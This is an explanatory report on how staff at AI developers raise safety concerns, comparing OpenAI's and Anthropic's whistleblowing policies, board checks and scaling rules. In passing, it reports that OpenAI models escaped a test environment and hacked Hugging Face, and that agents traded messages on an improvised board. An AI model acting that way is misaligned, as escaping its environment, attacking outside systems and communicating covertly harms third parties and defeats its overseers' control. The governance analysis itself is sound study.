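# Internal dissent and escalation channels at AI developers

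## What is internal dissent at an AI developer, and who can be challenged?

Internal dissent occurs when people inside a company openly disagree with a decision made by its leadership or by a body that checks the leadership. AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the largest AI models. Dissent at these companies is mostly about risk: whether to train a more capable model, how closely to watch it while it runs, and when to release it. It may come from one engineer who thinks a colleague botched a safety test, or from a thousand people who sign a letter.

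An escalation channel is an established route for taking a concern past the person or team that would normally settle it, such as a hotline or a named officer. The oversight function consists of the people and bodies whose job is to check decisions, such as safety reviewers, compliance staff, a board committee or outside assessors. Working on AI safety does not automatically make someone part of the oversight function. For example, a researcher who studies how models deceive people has no more formal say over a release than an ordinary engineer, unless the company has given her a role in the decision.

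Internal dissent at AI developers drew wide attention in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. A New York Times report, carried by The Irish Times and drawing on a dozen employees, described staff at several developers meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners to organise. How much dissenting staff can achieve depends a good deal on who has the power to decide.

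### Who decides and who checks at OpenAI

Since its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has had a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, above a public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Inside the corporation, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, the leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

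The committee matters most to someone who thinks the executives have got a release wrong. OpenAI (2025) said it has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI's restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed that the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it had formally requested two delays. He also testified that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

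Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reported that testimony and called it encouraging, but gave reasons the committee may still be weak. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. Apart from Kolter, every director of the nonprofit also sat on the corporation's board. The agreements require a second director who serves only the nonprofit, but OpenAI had not named one when the group wrote in September 2026. A concern escalated to the top may therefore reach people who have already heard the corporation's side in another meeting.

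OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), published to meet Californian and European law, names the people who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief security and compliance officers, the general counsel and the executive leadership. A researcher who thinks the framework's rules are too weak has to persuade someone on that list. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage from training to release and adds that the review's determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That wording allows determinations that reach neither body.

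### Who decides and who checks at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, works mainly by choosing directors. The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust was created because the law permits directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public for how they do it. The Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to act through the directors it elects.

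The Trust can elect four of the board's seven directors, but in early October 2026 it did not have a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the board then consisted of Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (the company's president), one director whom investors had elected, three whom the Trust had elected, and an empty seat that was the Trust's to fill. The chief executive breaks ties, so if the Trust's three directors had opposed the other three on a challenge to Amodei, he would have had the deciding vote.

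Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before a company sells shares to the American public, proposes a new governance arrangement. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, the Trust would elect a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes in elections for the remaining directors and on shareholder proposals generally. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters. It is debatable how secure the Trust's majority would be. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a reposted news item and therefore a weak source, says that the seventh and potentially tie-breaking director would need the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Reuters separately reported that Daniela Amodei will sit on that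 committee.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, Anthropic's staff would hold part of the power to override the body that checks their bosses.

The Trust has also had some safety powers since April, according to the change log of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2026). It receives regular briefings, can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, and must approve the choice of reviewers. These powers help the Trust get information but don't let it stop a release. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the Trust fills. The newest trustee is Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn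 (2026) reported in October. Mowshowitz complains that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, which would matter to an employee who brought it a technical objection.

Many directors work part-time and depend on management for information, a weakness that Schuett, Reuel and Carlier pointed out in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) and that both companies' checks share. An employee who goes directly to the board may be its only source that management did not select. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers and pass their cases to the directors responsible for risk, but they warn that a clumsy attempt could easily make things worse.

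### Who is challenging whom

People use "dissent" for a researcher's plea to the chief executive, a safety reviewer's refusal to endorse a launch, and a staff campaign against the board. It helps to distinguish these because they differ in who is challenging whom.

When staff challenge executives, they object to a decision that belongs to someone above them. After Coxon resigned, AI workers urged their companies' leaders to pause development. The workers had no formal power over the decision, so the leaders could listen and still continue.

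Oversight staff who challenge executives are doing their job, not rebelling, whether a Safety Advisory Group recommends stronger safeguards or a board committee asks for a delay. OpenAI's rules let executives reject the advisers' recommendation, even when doing so is unwise. Bypassing an oversight body is different from overruling it. Schuett and colleagues cite Axon, a maker of police equipment, which announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

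Staff may also challenge the oversight body, because they find it too lax, too strict or badly chosen. Google shut down an outside advisory council on AI a week after announcing it, amid strong objections to some of its members from Google employees and others. OpenAI's staff turned against their board in November 2023. In cases like these, dissenters can be right about the people they oppose and still leave the company with nobody to check it. Dissent therefore differs from an attack on oversight in large part by whether the oversight body can still do its work afterwards.

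### From a meeting to a resignation

Forms of dissent can be ordered roughly by how much control the company loses over the matter and how hard they are for the dissenter to undo.

The mildest form of dissent is an argument in a meeting, a message in a group chat or a direct appeal to an executive. It is easy to do and leaves little trace. When Coxon quit, an Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had only said what they had all been saying, which suggests that a worry can be widely shared in private before anyone outside hears of it. Filing a concern creates a record and, ideally, obliges someone to answer. OpenAI has a written policy for filing safety concerns and lists escalation by employees among the ways it detects safety incidents. Anthropic has added an intermediate option that lets staff ask informally about a possible breach of its scaling policy when they are not sure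 they have seen one.

A petition makes it harder for managers to treat an objection as one person's quirk. A report to a regulator puts the question before someone the executives do not employ. A public statement takes it to outsiders directly, without going through an official. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, and he kept his job. Resignation comes last because it usually ends the dissenter's access to the evidence and to the people who decide.

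Nobody has to take these in order. The appeals to executives in September 2026 came after a public resignation, from people who had stayed.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for this choice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at once and so gives voice time to work.

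Hirschman argued that voice works best where exit is possible but not too easy. Being able to leave strengthens dissenters by making their threat to leave credible. But voice takes effort and its results are uncertain, so fewer people bother with it when they have a comfortable alternative. The people who leave first also tend to be those who care most about quality and would have complained most effectively. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to make a fuss had switched to road transport, and public money kept the railway going without them.

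AI developers fit the pattern well because a good researcher can usually find work at a rival. Schuett and colleagues note reports that the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI over its commercial strategy. If those reports are right, OpenAI lost a group of senior people who would have argued for caution inside it, and gained a competitor. The argument for leaving is that a rival can change the industry in ways that a frustrated employee cannot. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, raised Hirschman's question when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September 2026. She urged AI workers to ask themselves both whether to leave and "how to use your leverage in staying".

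### What is unusual about AI developers

Plenty of industries have whistleblowers. A few features make this one harder, and one makes it easier.

The company holds most of the evidence. Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations and advised that stopping it was not required. The public learned of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21. Between those dates, only an insider could have objected. But even insiders can miss the significance of what they see, as a team did when it noticed, as early as May, that agents were trading messages on an improvised board.

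Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work close to a developer's staff, are supposed to narrow this gap. OpenAI named four organisations for the role in November, including Apollo Research. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore cannot count on a confidential talk with Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such arrangements yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

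Many of the feared harms also involve no illegal act at the point when someone could still prevent them. Training a more powerful model is legal even if some of the people training it think it is reckless. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking its framework of May 2026. But it also has a separate Preparedness Framework, which is stricter in places and which the company says sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. An employee who sees OpenAI break a promise in the Preparedness Framework may have no evidence of a legal violation, which would make the complaint hard to take to a regulator.

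Dissent can also come from honest disagreement among people who know the subject. Altman and Amodei have both written that AI could do grave harm, so when their staff disagree with them, it is often about pace and whether Chinese rivals would pull ahead during a pause. Measurements do not settle these disagreements. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that confidently ruling out one of its danger thresholds, for AI that can do AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two competent reviewers can disagree about the same results, and an executive who overrules one of them may be acting in good faith.

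Researchers have a financial reason to stay silent. Much of their pay is equity, which typically vests over several years and stops vesting when they leave. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning stock market listings when the protests of September 2026 began. An employee who argues for a long pause at such a time is arguing for something that could lower the value of her own shares.

Researchers can dissent more easily when they are hard to replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for such researchers in 2025 drove a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep them. Researchers and other employees say they helped to move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards working with lawmakers, and Greg Brockman,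 its president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources on the companies' motives are mostly unnamed, and the staff have an interest in claiming the credit. The researchers' leverage still seems plausible, because a developer that loses its best scientists falls behind.

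This leverage is also very unevenly spread. A compliance officer or junior engineer who sees the same danger has no rival company offering her a fortune, and depends far more on the formal channels. Leverage also does not guarantee protection from dismissal. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

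## What happens to a safety concern filed at OpenAI?

An OpenAI employee who can't credibly threaten to leave for a rival has to rely mostly on the company's written procedure, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The current version dates from January 12, 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have updated it by early December, though it changed many other safety practices after the Hugging Face attack.

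The policy covers employees, interns and contractors, and it separates reports of misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct is conduct that breaks the law or an OpenAI policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The policy calls for an investigation of misconduct but only a review of AI safety concerns, which is a much looser process.

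OpenAI prefers to settle most safety concerns before they reach Compliance, the team that runs the review. It encourages staff to raise them during ordinary work, such as in research discussions and launch meetings, and expects managers to pass them on promptly. Employees can also go to Compliance without trying those options first, directly or through the Integrity Line, a round-the-clock service for anonymous reports that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024.

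### How OpenAI handles misconduct

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. Someone then confirms that no conflict of interest exists and passes the report to the right team. A credible allegation that somebody broke the law or a company policy goes to investigators, who usually come from Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams. If the allegation is serious enough, OpenAI may also notify the Audit Committee of its board. OpenAI may not investigate a report that is too vague.

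The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether a violation occurred. The investigator then discusses the findings with departments such as HR, and agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". The employee who made the report gets an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and later learns the outcome as far as privacy and the law allow. For some complaints, including retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has punished them for making the report.

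The 30-day deadline applies to an update rather than a finding, so an investigation can run much longer. The manager's involvement is a more serious weakness, because an investigator who finds against a senior executive may have to agree on the outcome with someone who depends on that executive. The policy has no separate procedure for such cases.

### How OpenAI handles an AI safety concern

When someone escalates an AI safety concern, Compliance reviews it with experts on the subject. According to OpenAI, they assess whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with "sufficient information". If Compliance concludes that this is the case, it treats the matter as a business or policy decision and closes it. Otherwise, it can send the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

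OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance also does not judge whether the decision was correct. If executives read and understood a report warning that a model could help a terrorist but released the model anyway, Compliance could still find that the right people had decided on sufficient information. An employee who thought the decision reckless could report it to an outside authority, but the policy gives her no appeal inside the company.

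Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release. The leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, and it can decide without the group taking part. If an employee objects to a release that Altman himself approved, Compliance already knows that the right decision maker was involved.

The second half is more useful to her. If she has a test result that the decision makers never saw, they decided on insufficient information, and Compliance has a reason to escalate. If she has read the same evidence as they did and finds it more alarming, her case is much weaker. The policy therefore works better for passing on missing facts than for contesting someone's judgement, but many arguments about pace and risk at AI developers are about judgement.

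An advantage of the safety review over a misconduct investigation is that it can reach people with the power to change a launch. But Compliance decides whether the board's committee hears of the concern, and the policy gives the employee no right to send it there herself.

She also gets fewer assurances. OpenAI sets no deadline for acknowledging an AI safety concern or giving an update, and it mentions no check for conflicts of interest among the experts. Compliance will tell her when the review ends and share the outcome "to the extent appropriate". No one is scheduled to ask her a month later whether she has suffered for raising the concern. If she has, she can report that as retaliation, which OpenAI would investigate as misconduct, unlike her original concern.

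### An invented case: a gap in the monitoring

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI is nine days from launching a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases such a model. Staff describe those safeguards, and any notable limitations of the information about them, in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group.

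An engineer discovers that the system for catching dangerous requests doesn't cover one of the products that will use the model, though the Safeguards Report describes the coverage as complete. She tells the launch lead, who says the gap is small and his team will close it after the release. The framework entitles employees to a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information, so she asks for one. The group recommended the launch, and the summary doesn't mention the gap.

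She reports to Compliance that the launch breaks the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's first example of an AI safety concern is noncompliance with the framework, so her report goes to a review, which doesn't have to establish whether the launch lead broke a rule. Compliance has no deadline, so the launch could happen before anyone answers her. Once Compliance finds an expert, they have to work out together whether the people who approved the launch knew about the gap in monitoring. If they knew and thought it tolerable, Compliance can close the matter. If not, Compliance should tell the leadership, which can then delay the launch, limit it to the products that the monitoring covers, or accept the risk.

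If the engineer also has a message in which the launch lead tells a colleague to leave the gap out of the Safeguards Report, she can report it as misconduct, which at OpenAI includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies. She should hear back within two business days, and an investigator with no conflict of interest can collect the launch lead's documents and question him. He may lose his job. But the investigator decides whether he violated a policy, not whether the model is safe to release, and the engineer's 30-day update could arrive three weeks after the launch.

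The policy doesn't provide for delaying a launch while either process runs. The engineer who wants to stop this launch would probably do better with the safety review, despite its looseness, because it can get the missing fact to the people who are about to decide. A misconduct report is better for holding the launch lead to account. She could reasonably file both, and nothing in the policy prevents it.

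The difference between the two reports lies in the launch lead's state of mind, which the person reporting will rarely know. Staff need evidence of intention to get an investigation, which is usually how such evidence is found. OpenAI eases this problem by telling staff to report behaviour even when they are unsure that it amounts to misconduct. It does not explain who decides how a report is classified, but Compliance seems likely to, since it manages the Integrity Line and oversees the review of reports.

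She may have another way to get an investigation. OpenAI requires intent only for violations of its own AI safety policies, so even an unintentional breach of the law counts as misconduct. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce with penalties, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. If she can argue that the launch also breaks that commitment, she would seem to be alleging a legal violation. The same monitoring gap would then get an investigation because she had cited a different document.

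If the launch goes ahead and someone exploits the gap, she can also report a possible safety incident. Under OpenAI's separate response plan for incidents, a team determines the root cause, scope and impact, works to contain the damage and checks whether the company must notify the authorities. This investigation would come too late to affect the decision to launch. OpenAI's handling of such a case may also change, since The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

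### Anonymity, outside reports and private chats

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which means with a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The engineer would therefore keep her protection if she were wrong about the monitoring gap, but not if she reported something she knew to be false or misleading. Retaliation includes subtle treatment such as isolating someone, but OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. An employee who gets a bad review after a complaint may find it hard to prove that the review was retaliation.

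If she reports anonymously, Compliance can send her questions through the Integrity Line without learning who she is. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify her. But an anonymous report is safer when many people could have written it, and perhaps five people know that the monitoring has a gap. The launch lead remembers which of them complained to him about it.

Staff may also report to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police, Congress or the California Attorney General's hotline, without telling OpenAI. OpenAI describes the hotline as open to reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues as well as legal violations. Journalists and outside safety researchers do not count as outside authorities. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and when it announced the policy, it said that staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in a legally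 protected disclosure, because of the technology's implications for national security.

Employees in the European Union get somewhat more protection. An appendix to the policy bars OpenAI from revealing the identity of someone who files a report to anyone except authorised staff without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it. It also describes limited circumstances in which European law may protect someone who goes public, such as when she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger. In Ireland, the wrongdoing that staff can report includes gross mismanagement and endangering health or safety. An engineer in Dublin might therefore be able to report a dangerous launch as wrongdoing, while a colleague in San Francisco could report it only as a safety concern.

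The list of misconduct includes using "non-approved communication channels", under business records, and creating or using alternative channels without authorisation, under security. Companies have ordinary reasons for such rules, since courts can require them to keep records and secrets leak through private apps. But some of the dissent at AI developers in 2026 took place in encrypted chats. An employee who discusses a safety concern that way may give OpenAI grounds for discipline, regardless of whether the concern is right.

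OpenAI protects raising a concern, but not every way of raising it. The same distinction matters in the dispute over the three dismissals of October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the dismissals to the mishandling of sensitive information, while the dismissed researchers call that reason a pretext.

### What changed after the 2024 version

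The previous version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), was three pages long and contained no deadlines. Staff could go to their manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the role of the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the complaint turned into a dispute. It added that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason, because they work at will, and that those dismissed could lose lucrative future payouts.

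In 2024 OpenAI had no separate process for AI safety concerns. If an employee objected to a launch or to the research roadmap without alleging misconduct, the policy referred her concern to the teams responsible for the subject, which might well have made the decision she objected to. The 2026 policy is clearly better for her because Compliance tracks the concern and there is a stated path for it to reach the board's committee.

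The change looks less favorable for someone who reports a broken rule. The 2024 policy listed violations of company AI safety policies as examples of misconduct, without requiring intent, and OpenAI committed to investigating misconduct fairly and in a timely way. This suggests that the hypothetical engineer would have got an investigation in 2024 even without the incriminating message, though that isn't certain, because the sentence on investigations mentioned only the law, regulation and the Employee Handbook. But in 2026 OpenAI moved noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework that is neither intentional nor illegal to the process that it says is not a formal investigation.

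OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy does not promise an investigation. This fits badly with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote while the 2024 policy was in force. In the framework, OpenAI undertakes to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance and to take corrective action where reports prove true. It directs employees to the Raising Concerns Policy to make such reports. OpenAI could reply that expert review is the appropriate way to investigate most technical breaches. If so, it would help to state that in both documents.

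The 2026 policy also drops two smaller provisions from the 2024 policy. One forbade staff to try to discover who had made an anonymous report, though OpenAI still commits to respecting anonymity. The other asked staff not to conduct their own investigations. Dropping that request probably helps employees who need to check their facts before reporting a concern.

### What outside reviewers found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, assessed OpenAI's arrangements before the 2026 revision. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI 8 out of 10 for its reporting channels and 2 for how it investigates reports. OpenAI scored zero for acknowledging reports within a week, for telling people the status of an investigation within three months, and for allowing appeals. It has since set targets for acknowledgement and updates, but only for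 reports of misconduct, and it has still not provided for appeals.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a German nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, reviewed the new policy two weeks after its release. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive of its kind at any frontier AI company and judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI welcomed the central role of Compliance, the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new timelines. It had sent its criticisms of the 2024 policy to OpenAI's leadership, but OpenAI told the group that a revision was already under way, so it is hard to know how much difference the criticism made.

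The assessment was preliminary, and it seems too generous on two points. All the timelines it praises appear under the misconduct heading, so a researcher who files a safety concern can't rely on any of them. The separate category it counts as progress also removed unintentional breaches of the Preparedness Framework from the group of concerns that are investigated.

AIWI was more critical of the policy's structure. It could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal team, HR and the executives, or whether the experts advising Compliance come from inside or outside the company. It found no appeal process and no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the result. It doubted that the promise against retaliation gives employees any protection they could enforce in court beyond what the law already provides. It also found that the policy omits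 several duties that California imposes on internal channels, such as monthly updates to the person who reported. OpenAI may do some of these things in practice, as AIWI acknowledged, but an employee deciding whether to report has only the written policy to judge by.

The group advises such an employee to see an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious. It cites research that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If nearly everybody tells their employer first, nearly all the retaliation cases will come from people who did, so the figure doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator. The advice is still sensible, because an employee's legal protection can depend on whom she told and in what order.

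### Is the separate process for safety concerns a good design?

OpenAI's argument for it is that judging safety concerns takes a lot of context. An investigator who is good at uncovering expense fraud can't tell whether a monitoring system that misses one product is adequate, because that depends on what the model can do, who uses the product and which other safeguards remain. She would have to ask the experts anyway.

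A formal investigation also looks for someone who did something wrong, but many safety disputes are honest disagreements in which nobody did. If every challenge to a launch put a colleague under investigation, staff might challenge fewer launches, and the people running them might become more careful about what they wrote down. An informal review can also be quick. With nine days to go, a determined compliance officer could get the hypothetical engineer's evidence to the Safety Advisory Group in an afternoon.

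The case against the design is that nobody independent decides whether the employee is right. Compliance is part of the company whose decision she is challenging. Few people understand a new frontier model well, so the experts Compliance consults may include some who helped build or approve the model. If they conclude that the right people made the decision, the process ends, and the board committee that could have overruled those people may never learn of the objection.

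Experts should take part in the review because it requires context, but the process could still have a deadline, a conflict check and an appeal, none of which requires anyone in Compliance to understand biology. OpenAI could let an employee send a one-page objection to the Safety and Security Committee whenever Compliance closes a concern about severe harm. The committee's members are part-time and would need help sorting the serious objections from the rest, but OpenAI could reduce the number by accepting only objections about risks that the Preparedness Framework covers.

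What happens to a safety concern currently depends heavily on who runs Compliance and how willing that person is to raise concerns with the board. Outsiders cannot check how well this works, because the policy does not commit OpenAI to publishing how many safety concerns it receives, how many reach the committee or how often a concern changes a launch.

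## How do other developers' channels compare?

OpenAI has at least published its whistleblowing policy, so staff can read the rules before they report and outsiders can criticise them. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) found that only two of six major developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published such a policy by that December. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had published fragments or nothing.

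### Anthropic's route for reporting breaches

Anthropic's policy covers only complaints that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who suspects fraud or harassment has to use other policies, which AIWI noted were not yet public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more safety channels: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

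Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and directors, though AIWI thought it also covered research partners and the organisations that test its models. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, that he believed it was unclear whether such testers could use other developers' internal channels at all. Testers also know that a developer can refuse them access next time.

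Reports go through NAVEX, a commercial service that allows anonymity. In the December 2025 version, they went to Jared Kaplan, who was then the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of implementing the scaling policy. Reports about Kaplan went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic expanded the channels in February 2026 and posted the new version a month later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets minimum requirements for the reporting route. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to him. Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, correcting any problems it finds and documenting both the reports and the findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, substantiated or not. If a substantiated report involves a material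 safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

The hypothetical engineer who found the monitoring gap at OpenAI would get somewhat more from Anthropic's process, if the gap broke one of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic promises to investigate any report of noncompliance, so she wouldn't need to show that anyone broke the rule on purpose. The board would eventually hear of her report even if the investigator rejected it. But the scaling policy sets no deadline beyond "promptly", and a quarterly update might reach the board well after the launch.

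The weak point is that the officer's duties overlap. He approves decisions to train and release models, interprets the scaling policy, and receives reports that the company has broken it. He and the chief executive also have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough. A researcher who thinks he has interpreted a rule too leniently may therefore end up reporting this to him, unless she picks another recipient.

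Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring that at least one director receive any report about the officer's own conduct. But Daniela Amodei is both a director and the president, so Anthropic could apparently meet the requirement without telling anybody outside its management.

About once a year, an outside firm also reviews whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in the scaling policy. Anthropic limits this review to procedure, so the firm could confirm that the company had investigated a complaint without assessing whether the company's conclusion was right.

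### What a report of noncompliance can enforce

An employee can only hold Anthropic to what its scaling policy requires at the time. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, which now requires much less.

Before the rewrite, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models unless it had implemented adequate safeguards. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to put stricter protections in place, and an employee who saw the company go ahead without them could report a breach. The old policy was somewhat flexible, however. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company could not implement the required protections immediately, it had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

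In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. One recommendation is that, at the highest level of capability, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a malicious employee with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, and it describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for safety work, as "not hard commitments".

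Two commitments to delay remain. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
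- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match their precautions and delay if it has to.

To report a breach of either commitment, an employee would need to know how far along competitors are or how good their safeguards are, which few people at Anthropic can know. Neither commitment applies if two competing developers are about equally far along and one has poor safeguards, although that is when many people would most want a company to stop.

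Some of what remains is enforceable. Anthropic must maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse or replace them with stronger ones. It must publish Risk Reports, and the chief executive and the officer must share each report, the internal feedback on it and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must both approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would make the danger unavoidable anyway. As at OpenAI, an employee has a much stronger case if information is missing, such as critical feedback that never reached the board, than if she only thinks a risk is too high.

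Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with everyone who has regular clearance, so fewer employees can check the full evidence. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to the sensitivity of some information and to its own growth.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main reason was that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and those that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models.

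Anthropic also found its own thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the protections needed for the most capable models looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

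Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and made compliance easy by defining the later safety levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, cautiously sided with Anthropic. It judged that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

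This is reasonable from the public's point of view, but less clearly so from an employee's. Even a pledge that Anthropic was likely to break under pressure had some use, because when the company broke it, any employee could have filed a report that someone had to investigate. A report that the company failed to "strongly consider" something is unlikely to lead to much.

The old pledge may have been weaker than this suggests, because a company that expects to breach a rule can amend it first. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to its newest models, so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question came mostly from many people using unguarded models, rather than from theft. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch for The Cognitive Revolution, called a change just before a launch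 weird, though not necessarily wrong. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the strength of a reporting route for breaches depends on the board's willingness to refuse amendments.

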